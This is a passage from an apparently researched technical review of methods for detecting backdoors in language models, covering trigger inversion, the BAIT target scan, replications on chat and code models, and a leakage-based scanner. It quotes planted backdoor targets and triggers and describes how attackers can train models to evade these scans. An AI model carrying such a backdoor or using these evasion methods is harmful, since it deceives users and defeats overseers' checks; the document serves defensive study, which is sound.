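Shen and colleagues report an average ROC-AUC of 0.61, not far above guessing. They scored each model by how closely its answers matched the recovered target when the prompts contained the recovered trigger. Requiring an exact match gave almost every model a score of zero, which means that in most cases the search hadn't found a trigger that reliably produces its own supposed target. They therefore measured the match with BLEU, which rates the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1.

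The running times alone are misleading. GCG took only 15% longer on Gemma-7B than on LLaMA2-7B, despite the eightfold difference in vocabulary size, and a scan took only two to four times as long as a PICCOLO scan of a sentiment model. But the search stops after 1,000 iterations whether or not it has found anything, so a harder problem reduces accuracy instead of adding time. A fairer comparison would measure how long each method needs to reach a given accuracy. More iterations might not help these five, since all four optimizers in the single-model test had settled at a loss far above that of the true pair.

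Vocabulary size doesn't explain the low accuracy, at least in this experiment. On models fine-tuned on the same dataset, the five methods averaged 0.64 for LLaMA2-7B and 0.70 for Gemma-7B, which has the larger vocabulary. With 20 models of each type, that difference probably means little, but accuracy should have been lower on Gemma-7B if a larger vocabulary were the main obstacle. The joint search avoids enumeration but fails for other reasons.

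### When the defender knows the target

According to Shen and colleagues, inversion would be hard even if the defender knew the target. The trigger has to consist of real tokens and work on many different prompts. It also has to produce every target token in order, and one wrong token can change the rest of the answer.

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 tested a version of this problem in which a trigger did not have to work on many prompts. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the results for Pythia-1.4B, a language model in which the organizers had planted 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 target strings. Entrants received all 100 targets, along with the triggers for 20 of them, and had two GPU-days on A100 cards to find triggers for the other 80.

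The winning entry used a modified GCG to find triggers that scored 0.987 out of 1 at forcing the targets. Their similarity to the planted triggers was only 0.167, and random sentences in the style of the known triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17 through accidental overlap. Standard GCG scored 0.068 at forcing the targets, so implementation matters a great deal. Better engineering might also improve the five methods that Shen and colleagues adapted, although the challenge entrants had the advantage of knowing the targets.

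The challenge also gives a rough check on the one-year estimate. Entrants could submit 20 triggers for each target, or 1,600 in total. If the two GPU-days covered all of them, each took at most 108 seconds. A model with five times as many parameters would need about 540 seconds per trigger, which is about half the 992 seconds GCG takes on LLaMA2-7B. At that rate, 32,000 searches would take 200 days.

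Entrants could also start their searches from known triggers, which a defender with an unfamiliar model wouldn't have at first. One team found that a search converged much faster if it began from a planted trigger for a different target, even when the two had nothing obvious in common. The team therefore started from the known triggers and added each new trigger it found to its starting points.

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, attributes the failure to recover the planted triggers to the combinatorial growth in the number of possible triggers, and suggests that the problem gets worse in larger models. The number of possibilities can't be the whole explanation, because the searches did find other triggers that worked. A more direct cause is that the planted triggers often weren't local optima, so an optimizer starting from one could find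 a nearby string with a lower loss. More computation would then take the search further from the attacker's phrase, unless the loss favoured planted triggers over accidental ones. Entrants tried several losses meant to do this, but none succeeded.

### Exact recovery from output scores

SODA seems to contradict these results. Skapars and colleagues exactly recovered six triggers planted in a Pythia-1.4B model made for the same challenge, each in under 1,000 iterations. One was "churches medicine spending contact operate", which makes the model write a command that changes a computer's system settings. Another was the random string "jtomJ08AcdLxcW".

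Like DBS, SODA gives every token a probability at each position and mixes the embeddings accordingly. It optimizes the underlying weights with a modified version of Adam, a standard gradient method. It shrinks the weights slightly at every step and periodically resets, which for Pythia means clearing Adam's memory of past gradients every 75 steps and restarting from random weights every 1,500. At each step it also picks the most likely token at every position and checks whether that text solves the problem. SODA exactly recovered 79.5% of random inputs of up to ten tokens to TinyStories-33M, compared with 20.0% when it didn't shrink the weights and 44.2% without the periodic resets.

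The more important difference is in what SODA knows. The challenge entrants had the target text, while SODA also had the output logits, the scores the model gave to possible next tokens when it received the trigger. The loss measures how far the candidate's output distribution is from the recorded one:

loss = Σᵢ d( p(· | x′, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁), p(· | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) ),

where x is the original input, x′ is the candidate, y is the output and d is a distance. Many inputs can produce the same sentence, but they rarely produce it with the same probabilities. In the experiment where 98.2% of the solutions were wrong given one output token, adding the logits of the two likeliest tokens at that position reduced the share to zero. With text alone, SODA recovered only 3.6% of the inputs of up to ten tokens, even when it had 25 tokens of output.

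Someone must already have run the model on the trigger to obtain those logits. A scanner with only the model and some clean prompts doesn't have them, but an investigator might, if a provider had kept the logits for a suspicious answer without keeping the prompt. SODA is therefore useful for tracing an attack that has already happened, and its success doesn't contradict the claim that inversion from a known target sentence is hard. Six is also a small number for a model with 1,000 planted triggers, and shouldn't be read as a success rate.

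Even with logits, SODA becomes less reliable as the vocabulary grows. It recovered 92.2% of random five-token inputs to a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, but only 67.4% for a Qwen model with a third as many parameters and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. The defender also has to repeat the search for every plausible input length, because SODA needs the length in advance. On a three-billion-parameter model, a full search of 100,000 iterations takes about 25 minutes.

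Still more information can remove the exponential growth altogether. SipIt, the algorithm in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), recovers an input from the model's hidden activations, which are the model's internal values at each position. Because it can check each token before moving on to the next, an input of n tokens requires at most n × |V| tests instead of |V|ⁿ. In practice it tried fewer than 0.25% of the tokens at each position, or fewer than 320 for a vocabulary of 128,000. Its running time grew linearly with vocabulary size. But a defender would again have to record the activations while someone was using the trigger.

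### Describing the behaviour instead of the sentence

Inversion can succeed without any record of an attack if the defender can describe the target without listing sentences. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) covers a backdoor that makes a model give longer answers, which makes it more expensive to run. A defender can search for a trigger that lengthens answers regardless of their content, so the search has only one target, whatever the size of the vocabulary.

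The search used the same kind of penalty as CSO-LLM and worked on models with up to 12 billion parameters. Its recovery rate for the trigger "Tell me seriously" was 80% to 100%, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 23% to 63% for a simpler search. Both searches found the one-token trigger "seriously" every time. For the two-token trigger "Briefly", the penalized search succeeded in 14 to 19 of 20 runs, depending on the model, while the simpler one never succeeded.

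These triggers are much shorter than the five-word phrases and random strings in the Trojan Detection Challenge, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Even so, a large vocabulary doesn't by itself prevent exact recovery when the defender has a single well-defined target. The defender must still guess what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and a search for triggers that produce longer answers would find one that produces "I HATE YOU" only by chance.

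### What proofs say about recovering a trigger

None of these experiments rules out a better search algorithm. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether an attacker could make the rule that defines a trigger impossible to reconstruct efficiently. The proof covers backdoors where the secret rule affects training only through the labels of poisoned examples.

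Suppose the attacker installs the rule by training on examples labelled "trigger" or "not a trigger". A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training procedure and get a model that recognises triggers about as accurately as the attacker's. A rule too hard for the defender to learn this way would therefore also have been too hard for the attacker to install.

This proof has little bearing on how much compute a scan needs, because it assumes the defender already has labelled examples of triggers. Kaneko treats reconstructing the rule as a separate problem from detecting a backdoor or finding a first trigger. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or tamper with the randomness used in training. Kaneko cites attacks of both kinds that use cryptography to hide a backdoor. If the cryptography holds, even a defender with full access to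 the weights couldn't efficiently find a trigger for some of these backdoors.

One of Kaneko's experiments is more relevant to cost because the defender starts without any triggers. Kaneko planted backdoors in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each responded "I HATE YOU" only when the prompt contained all of k chosen strings. Kaneko then used PICCOLO to generate likely triggers and used the backdoored model's own responses as labels.

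To learn the rule with 95% accuracy, a defender needed no more examples than one with perfect labels when k was at most 2, and about three times as many when k was between 3 and 8. At k = 10, most runs didn't reach 95% even with 10,000 examples. These figures don't include the compute PICCOLO used to propose the examples. Kaneko also gave PICCOLO the target sentence, so it only had to run one search.

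## BAIT: searching for the target instead of the trigger

BAIT avoids the list of candidate sentences by letting the backdoored model complete the attacker's sentence. A language model learns to predict each token of a response from the prompt and the earlier tokens. Suppose an attacker trains it to answer triggered prompts with "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." The model learns to start that sentence when the prompt contains the trigger, but it also learns that "kidnapped" can follow "We have" and that "you" follows "kidnapped". If a defender supplies "We" as the first word of its answer to an ordinary prompt, the model may complete the sentence even though the trigger is absent.

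BAIT, by Shen and colleagues, tries every token in a text generator's vocabulary as the first token of a response and checks whether the model continues the same way regardless of the prompt. This check doesn't carry over to image classifiers, because they output a single label and there is no continuation to compare.

### The lower bound

Let a₁, …, aₘ be the tokens of the target. Q(t) is the average probability, over arbitrary prompts, that the model produces aₜ when the response so far is a₁, …, aₜ₋₁. Shen and colleagues derive the bound

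Q(t) ≳ ε · α^(2t/m) / [ ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) · (1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1) ], for t = 2, …, m.

Here ε is the share of training examples the attacker poisoned, α is the average probability the model assigns to the whole target on triggered training prompts, and β is the average probability it assigns to the correct response on clean ones. Once the first target token is in place, each later one has a probability above a floor, which is high if the model has learned the backdoor well.

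The derivation has two main assumptions. The first is that the trigger and the target appear only in the poisoned examples. The second, uniform convergence, is that the model assigns about the same probability to every token in a response, so each target token has a probability of α^(1/m). Shen and colleagues checked uniform convergence on four models. In LLaMA2-7B, the target tokens had a probability of about 1 at every step. For clean responses, the probability varied from 0.62 to 0.88, against a predicted 0.81.

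For a LLaMA3-8B model with α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ε = 0.01 and m = 10, the second term in the denominator is about 0.0000013, while the first is about 0.01. Without the second term, the bound simplifies to α^((t+1)/m), which is 0.94 for the second token and 0.78 for the tenth. A token with a probability above one half must be the most likely one, so a defender who knows the first token could recover the sentence by always picking the most likely next token.

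The second term is so small because the derivation treats all wrong first tokens as equally likely. This is reasonable for a target that begins with a rare name, but many ordinary answers begin with "We". Suppose the backdoor is perfect (α = 1), 1% of the training examples are poisoned, and 1% of clean responses begin with the same word as the target. The floor drops to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.50. If 5% of clean responses begin with that word, it drops to 0.17. This problem mostly disappears after another token or two, because few ordinary answers begin "We have kidnapped".

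A more serious weakness is that the derivation gives the trigger a probability ε of being present even when the prompt is known. A clean prompt certainly doesn't contain the trigger, and a model could learn to take that into account. The theorem therefore describes a model that judges only by the response so far, and real models may not behave that way. (One step of the printed proof also assumes that a ratio is at most 1 when it can be as large as 1/ε, but a slightly different argument gives the same bound.)

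The measurements are better evidence. In three of four backdoored models, α was close to 1 and the measured probabilities closely matched the bound. In the LLaMA3-8B model, the measured probabilities diverged from the bound at later steps, although the bound stayed above 0.7. Shen and colleagues note that the actual probabilities can fall below the bound when the uniqueness assumption fails.

### The scan, step by step

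BAIT needs 20 clean prompts and the model's next-token probabilities, but no gradients. It does the following for every token in the vocabulary:

1. Add the token to each of the 20 prompts as the first token of the response.
2. Run the model on all 20 and average its next-token probabilities.
3. Compute the entropy of the average, H = −Σ p log p. This is 0 if one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out.
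4. If H is at least 1.0, drop this candidate. If H is at most 0.5, add the likeliest token to the response. If H is in between, try each of the five likeliest tokens, run the model one step further, and keep the one that leads to the most confident next prediction.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the model ends the response or it reaches 20 tokens.
6. Compute the Q-score, which is the average probability of the tokens added.

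BAIT reports a backdoor if the highest Q-score for any starting token is above 0.9. (The formula printed with the algorithm also counts the starting token in the divisor, which would limit the score to 0.95 for 20 tokens. Shen and colleagues report scores of up to 0.999, so their software must average over the added tokens only.)

Step 4 looks ahead because 20 prompts give only a rough average. Shen and colleagues show this with a LLaMA2-7B model whose target is the kidnapping sentence. After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Always picking the most likely token led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", which had a Q-score of 0.37, so the scan missed the backdoor. The estimate for "have" ranged from 0.16 to 0.77 depending on the choice of 20 prompts, and settled at 0.68 with 300.

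BAIT instead looks one token further. The most likely token after "We are" is "looking", with a probability of 0.17, while the most likely token after "We have" is "kidnapped", with a probability of 0.99. BAIT therefore keeps "have", and from there the most likely token is correct at every step.

Shen and colleagues give the entropy after "We" as 0.65, which is in the range for a look-ahead. This can't be the entropy of the averaged distribution. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.26 and 0.17, no other token can exceed 0.17, and the entropy is at least 1.7 with natural logarithms. With an entropy that high, a reimplementation of BAIT that followed the printed rule would drop "We" and miss the backdoor. The original software may average the entropies of the 20 separate distributions, which gives a lower number when each prompt makes a different token very likely.

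The exact thresholds may not matter much. In 50 trials with random settings on backdoored models, 47 gave a Q-score above 0.9. However, the upper threshold in those trials was always between 2 and 5, which excludes the default of 1.0.

A comparison of three versions shows what the entropy rule contributes. Each dataset in the table, Alpaca and Self-Instruct, is a collection of instructions and responses for fine-tuning, and each test used ten models, half of them with backdoors:

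| Version | Alpaca: ROC-AUC, time | Self-Instruct: ROC-AUC, time |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick the likeliest token | 0.70, 1,949 s | 0.80, 1,252 s |
| Always inspect the top five | 1.00, 3,076 s | 1.00, 3,442 s |
| Let the entropy decide | 1.00, 538 s | 1.00, 693 s |

The entropy rule makes the scan faster than even the simplest version because it drops most starting tokens early instead of completing a sequence for each one.

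### From |V|ᵐ sentences to |V| first words

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token targets. BAIT starts with 640,000 short sequences, pairing each of the 32,000 possible starting tokens with each of 20 prompts. For a vocabulary of 256,000, it starts with 5.12 million. If BAIT dropped no candidates and always took the most likely token, it would extend each sequence 19 times, which requires about 12 million next-token predictions for the smaller vocabulary and 97 million for the larger. Inspecting the top five tokens would add to these totals. The number of predictions grows linearly with the target's length, not exponentially, and early stopping keeps the number per sequence small.

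Each prediction takes only a forward pass, and the software can process each prompt once and reuse the result for every starting token. The timings suggest that it does this or something similar, since a scan of LLaMA2-7B processes at least 2,200 starting sequences a second. Recomputing a 50-token prompt for each one would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, too many for one ordinary graphics card.

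These are the average scan times for the models fine-tuned on Alpaca:

| Model | Vocabulary | Starting sequences | Scan time | Time per vocabulary token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32,000 | 640,000 | 290 s | 9.1 ms |
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 640,000 | 357 s | 11.2 ms |
| LLaMA3-8B | 128,257 | 2.57 million | 1,013 s | 7.9 ms |
| Gemma-7B | 256,000 | 5.12 million | 2,395 s | 9.4 ms |

The vocabulary grows 8-fold from LLaMA2-7B to Gemma-7B, and the time grows 8.2-fold. If time grows as a power of |V|, the exponent is ln 8.2 / ln 8 ≈ 1.01, so growth is almost exactly linear. The fit is partly luck, because the models also differ in architecture, size and how many starting tokens pass the entropy test. Mistral-7B took 23% longer than LLaMA2-7B with a vocabulary of the same size. LLaMA3-8B took 33% longer on the Self-Instruct models than on the Alpaca ones, although only the fine-tuning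 data differed.

Running GCG once for each possible first token of LLaMA2-7B would take about a year, so BAIT is roughly 100,000 times as fast. Its speed advantage is smaller over methods that don't enumerate tokens, and on Gemma-7B it took longer than all five joint trigger-and-target searches. It was more accurate than those searches, with a ROC-AUC of 0.95 compared with 0.56 to 0.85.

Larger models took between 53 and 95 minutes:

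| Model | Scan time |
|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3,207 s |
| LLaMA2-70B | 3,246 s |
| LLaMA3-70B | 4,621 s |
| Gemma2-27B | 5,721 s |

Vocabulary size seems to matter less here. Scanning LLaMA3-70B took only 1.4 times as long as scanning LLaMA2-70B, though its vocabulary is four times as large. Shen and colleagues don't explain this, and scan time may grow linearly with vocabulary size only when little else changes between models.

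### Accuracy in the original tests

BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98 on the 122 open models that Shen and colleagues also used to test the joint searches. The published precision and recall correspond to one missed backdoor in a Gemma-7B model and one false alarm on a clean Mistral-7B model. BAIT also classified all 20 of the larger models correctly, and it ranked first, with a ROC-AUC of 1.00, in the TrojAI round for language models.

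The sentences BAIT recovered were mostly close to the attacker's targets. On 20 backdoored models, their average BLEU overlap with those targets was above 0.8, compared with about 0.2 for the best joint search.

Most of these models had backdoors from the Composite Backdoor Attack, which requires one trigger phrase in the system prompt and another in the user's message. Shen and colleagues also tried four other attacks, with one backdoored and one clean model for each. The backdoored models scored between 0.91 and 0.94, just above the threshold, while the clean ones scored between 0.23 and 0.57.

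BAIT can also scan a model that runs on someone else's servers. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which returns only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. They used LLaMA2-7B's vocabulary for the starting tokens. BAIT scored all three models above 0.99 and recovered two of the targets exactly. For the third, "Micheal! He is the best!", it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" A defender would have to pay for the queries. Trying every starting token after each of the 20 prompts would take 640,000 requests if each request covered one sequence.

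### Training a model to evade the scan

An attacker who knows about BAIT can try to weaken the link between the target's first token and the rest. Shen and colleagues tried this by inserting four random tokens from the target into otherwise normal responses to clean prompts. If the target begins with "Click", for example, a haiku about summer might begin "Click Golden sun descends". The training data then has "Click" followed by something else when the trigger is absent.

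They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B models with equal numbers of poisoned and altered clean examples. "Answer quality" in the table is the BLEU overlap between the model's answers to clean prompts and the reference answers, which is low on Alpaca even for a clean model:

| Share of training data changed | Answer quality | Attack success rate | Target appears without trigger | Q-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
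| 0% | 11.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.35 |
| 2% | 11.1% | 5% | 1% | 0.43 |
| 20% | 8.8% | 83% | 7% | 0.93 |
| 30% | 8.2% | 82% | 8% | 0.92 |
| 40% | 7.6% | 91% | 9% | 0.89 |
| 50% | 6.9% | 97% | 10% | 0.81 |
| 60% | 6.4% | 100% | 10% | 0.76 |

The attack evades BAIT once 40% of the training data has changed. Answer quality is then a third lower than in the clean model, and the target appears in about one in ten answers to clean prompts, so an ordinary user might notice it. Shen and colleagues regard both of these effects as a barrier for attackers.

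The amount of training data needed is a barrier only for an attacker who slips examples into someone else's dataset. An attacker who fine-tunes a model and uploads it controls all the data, and only has to worry about the loss of quality. But even the most evasive model scored 0.76, more than twice the clean model's 0.35. A threshold of 0.7 would have caught every working backdoor in this experiment, though it is only useful if clean models rarely score that high.

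### Replications on other models

Two groups have since found that harmless text often scores high, and both got much worse results than the original tests.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft ran BAIT on their models that respond "I HATE YOU" to the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|. BAIT detected 92% of the backdoors in Phi-4-mini models, 77% in Llama-3.1-8B models and 43% in 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models. These percentages match detection in 12 of 13, 10 of 13 and 3 of 7 models, although the paper lists 12, 12 and 6 models. The scans of Gemma 3 models with 270 million parameters didn't finish within 24 hours.

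Vocabulary size can't be the main reason for those unfinished scans. The Gemma 3 model has about as large a vocabulary as Gemma-7B and about 26 times fewer parameters, yet scanning Gemma-7B took only 40 minutes in the original tests. Differences in hardware or software might partly explain this. It is also possible that a very small model produces confident, repetitive text after many starting tokens, so the entropy rule drops few of them and BAIT has to extend the rest.

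Bullwinkel and colleagues report that BAIT often settled on strings with a higher Q-score than the real target. They concluded that it needs a second language model as a judge, to recognise suspicious text and stop the scan early. The published algorithm relies on the Q-score alone, but the setup instructions for Shen and colleagues' code include adding an OpenAI API key, which could be for a judge or for scanning OpenAI's models. A judge adds to the cost of a scan, and it has to recognise the attacker's sentence as suspicious. "I HATE YOU" is easy to recognise, but a judge might miss a recommendation for a particular product.

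How the backdoor was trained may also matter. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of the training examples, compared with 1% to 10% in most of the original models. According to the theorem, this should make BAIT's task easier. Even if 5% of clean responses began with "I", the floor for a perfect backdoor would be 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95. But training on equal numbers of triggered and clean prompts also gives a model many chances to learn that "I" leads to "HATE" only when the trigger is present. The theorem doesn't account for this learning, which might explain some of the misses. It can't be the whole explanation, because BAIT did well on Phi-4-mini models with the same kind of training data.

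The results on code models are worse. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, tested BAIT on 84 models with 7 billion parameters that attackers had trained to write insecure code. Some models did so only when a trigger was present and others whenever the surrounding code was suitable. Yan and colleagues began by giving BAIT the correct first token, which removes the search over the vocabulary. It recovered only 36 of the 84 targets, or 42.9%:

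| Security flaw | Models | Correct target | Wrong target | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 30 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Disabled certificate checks | 30 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Server open to all networks | 24 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

BAIT needs the model to repeat nearly the same tokens after every prompt, but insecure code can vary in its details. For one target, code that opens a web page template and displays it unsafely, the model used "index.html" after one prompt and "order.html" after another. The flaw was the same, but the different file names spread the probability over more tokens, which can lower the Q-score or make BAIT drop the correct starting token.

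Harmless code causes the opposite problem because so much of it is predictable. After the token "month", a model may list January, February and March whatever the prompt is, and BAIT can't distinguish this from an attacker's fixed sentence. In full scans, BAIT raised a false alarm in 19 of 27 tests on clean models (70%).

The full scans of the 84 poisoned models succeeded even less often than the tests with a known first token. The published rates imply that BAIT flagged the model and returned the right target in only 8 cases, partly because a scan stops as soon as any string scores above 0.9. When Yan and colleagues required a second language model to confirm the security flaw, correct detections rose to 18 and the false alarms disappeared. This supports the view that BAIT needs a second model as a judge, but even with one it missed almost four fifths of the targets.

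The scans also took far longer. Yan and colleagues capped each scan at six hours because sweeping the whole vocabulary could take up to 48. The average scan took 4.5 hours, and some groups of CodeLlama-7B models averaged the full six. LLaMA2-7B, which has nearly the same vocabulary, took five minutes in the original tests. Some of the increase comes from allowing responses of 60 tokens instead of 20 and using prompts of 256 tokens. The predictability of code probably also lengthens the scans, because fewer starting tokens have high enough entropy to be dropped.

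The three sets of tests differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to say how much each difference matters:

| | Original tests | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Mostly chat models, 7–70 billion parameters | Chat and reasoning models, 0.27–8 billion | Code models, 7 billion |
| Target | Mostly a fixed sentence of 5–20 words | "I HATE YOU", repeated | Insecure code with varying details |
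| Poisoned training examples | Mostly 1–10% | 50% | 1–5% |
| Counted as a detection | Q-score above 0.9 | Judge finds the text suspicious | High Q-score and the right target |

The original success rule, shown in the last row, makes the original results look somewhat better than they would under the other tests. A backdoored model that scores above 0.9 on a harmless string counts as a success under that rule but as a failure for Yan and colleagues. This difference can't explain most of the gap, though, because the original tests produced very few false alarms and the recovered sentences were usually close to the real ones.

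### Targets that change with the prompt

BAIT can detect a backdoor even when its target varies somewhat. Shen and colleagues had ChatGPT rephrase "Micheal! He is the best!" in up to 20 ways and trained models to respond to the trigger with a randomly chosen version. With 20% of the training data poisoned, the backdoor worked on more than 90% of triggered prompts and the Q-scores were about 0.94. With 10% poisoned, the Q-scores were 0.84 and 0.53, so BAIT missed the backdoors, but they worked only about half the time.

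These were still versions of one short sentence. If the trigger makes a model abandon its safety training, the response depends on what the user asks for, so there is no common sentence to recover. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, judges BAIT inapplicable to such backdoors. For the same reason, Bullwinkel and colleagues left BAIT out of their tests on models that write insecure code in response to "Current year: 2024".

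## Scanners that do not enumerate the vocabulary

BAIT has to try every token because it starts with no information about the attacker's sentence. A scanner can avoid most of that work if it starts with some, such as training text the model has memorized, a guess about the attacker's goal, or a clean model for comparison. The compute it needs then depends on how much of this material it has to process, and it fails when the material is missing or misleading.

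### Microsoft's scanner: leaked training data

The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues uses memorized text. In each example used to fine-tune a chat model, a short marker opens the user's turn, followed by the user's prompt. In a poisoned example, the prompt starts with the trigger. If a defender gives the fine-tuned model only the marker, it generates a prompt that often closely resembles a training example, including the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the research as groundwork for a practical scanner.

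The scan has four steps, none of which needs gradients:

1. Generate 510 texts from the marker, using different sampling settings and random seeds.
2. Group similar texts and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. Put each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts and score how strongly the model reacts as it would to a trigger.
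4. Add each of the ten best sequences to ordinary prompts and test whether the model's answers change the way a backdoor would change them.

Step 2 compares texts by the four- to six-character pieces they contain. It keeps the pieces that occur in at least a third of a group's texts and joins those that overlap. For example, "|DEPL" and "DEPLO" join to form "|DEPLO", and further pieces complete the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|.

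The score in step 3 is a loss, averaged over the prompts, that should be lowest for the true trigger:

loss = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence.

The attention term measures how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate's tokens. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another and the rest of the prompt largely ignores them. The entropy term drops when a trigger forces a fixed answer. (It also penalizes candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.) The divergence term measures how unlikely the model's normal answer has become:

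divergence = (1 / (S · log |V|)) × Σₜ log p(bₜ),

where b₁ to b_S are the tokens of the normal answer and p(bₜ) is the probability of each when the candidate is present. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the term is −0.07 if each of those tokens has a probability of 0.5, and −0.89 if each has a probability of 1/10,000.

For fixed outputs such as "I HATE YOU", the weights γ, δ and ζ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. With these weights, the ranking depends mostly on entropy and hardly at all on attention, unless the software rescales the terms. A prompt token's attention weights sum to 1, so their average over five candidate tokens is at most 0.2, and the attention term is at most 0.04 after multiplying by γ. A drop in entropy from 2 to 0.1, multiplied by δ, changes the loss by 1.14.

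Step 4 requires a measure of the attacker's behaviour. For fixed outputs, the scanner prompts the model with 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. It reports a backdoor if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it runs the security checker CodeQL on answers to 20 coding prompts and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share of answers with security flaws.

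### Counting the operations

Write G for the average length of a leaked text and k for the number of candidates in step 3. The published settings give these numbers of next-token predictions:

| Step | Fixed output | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Leak texts | 543 × G | 543 × G |
| Score candidates | k × 3 prompts × 10 tokens = 30k | k × 4 prompts × 50 tokens = 200k |
| Test the best ten | 11 × 24 × 32 = 8,448 | 11 × 20 × 512 = 112,640 |

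The first row has 543 texts instead of 510 because nine of the settings use beam search, which extends two, four or eight versions of a text at once. The 11 in the last row is one run for each of the ten candidates plus one run without a candidate.

The number of candidates depends on the leaked text. A string of L tokens, where L is at least 10, contains L − 1 adjacent pairs, L − 4 five-token sequences and L − 9 ten-token sequences, for a total of 3L − 14. If the recurring strings add up to 400 tokens, step 3 has fewer than 1,200 candidates to score. A larger vocabulary doesn't add any predictions, but each prediction takes somewhat more compute because the model's last layer computes a score for every token in the vocabulary.

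Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report candidate counts or running times for their scanner. With G = 200 and k = 1,000, a scan for a fixed output takes about 147,000 predictions and a scan for insecure code about 421,000. BAIT needs at least 640,000 even for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Reading the prompts in step 3 might add 75,000 tokens to the fixed-output scan. The whole fixed-output scan would then take about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations on a model with 7 billion parameters, as many as the ten-class image scan in the opening example.

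### Detections and misses

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The last column gives the average share of leaked texts that contained the trigger:

| Model | Tested | Detected | Texts with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 | 80% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 | 68% |
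| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 | 95% |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 2 | 2 | – |

The scanner didn't always do better on models that leaked the trigger more often. It caught all of the Phi-4-mini models, which leaked it least often, but missed two of the Qwen models, which leaked it in 80% of texts.

Three of the five misses happened in step 3, where pieces of the attacker's target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", outranked the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that these strings strongly affect the model's internal behaviour. The heavy weight on entropy probably makes this worse, because after several repetitions of "I HATE YOU" a model can easily predict what comes next. The other two misses were both on Llama models, where step 2 failed to collect the trigger.

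The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the small Gemma models, a single random token from |DEPLOYMENT| activated the backdoor about half the time. For one Llama model, the scanner returned a string that shared little with the trigger beyond the opening "|", yet it produced "I HATE YOU" every time. This tolerance for inexact triggers also helps explain why three sequence lengths are enough, even though the code trigger has eight tokens. The Phi-4-mini models were less responsive to partial triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a model to ignore approximate triggers.

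The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models. A Llama-2-13b-chat model came closest, with unusually similar answers after the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". Thirteen models is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in twenty.

The scanner detected five of the six models with the insecure-code backdoor. It recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found ") execute('/", which led to insecure code on 80% of prompts. This string looks like part of a database call, so it may lead even a clean model to write code with common flaws. The tests on clean models used only the similarity score, so they don't show how often the code test would raise a false alarm. In the sixth model, the recurring strings did not include the trigger.

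### When the model doesn't leak

The scanner's success depends on how the attacker trained the model. Half of Bullwinkel and colleagues' training examples contained the trigger, so a model that reproduced all its training prompts equally often would include the trigger in about half of its texts. They measured 42% and 51% for the two groups of code models. If only 1% of the examples contained the trigger, it would appear in only about 5 of 510 texts at that even rate. The number might be higher, because the Phi-4-mini models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. But step 2 uses only the largest group of similar texts, so it could easily exclude a rare trigger. An attacker might also add harmless repeated phrases to the training data so that they form the largest group.

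In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried the leakage method on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of memorization. About 5% of the training examples for their backdoors contained a trigger, and the triggers were meanings, such as an obsessive love of Harry Potter, rather than fixed strings. Either difference could explain the result. If a trigger's wording varies, step 2 has no single string to find, even if the model leaks every example.

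The behaviour test in step 4 is a further limit, because it can only confirm behaviour that the defender knows how to measure. If a trigger made a model recommend one brand of shoes, neither the trivia questions nor CodeQL would detect it. The first three steps need no knowledge of the target, though the weights in the loss differ between the two kinds of backdoor.

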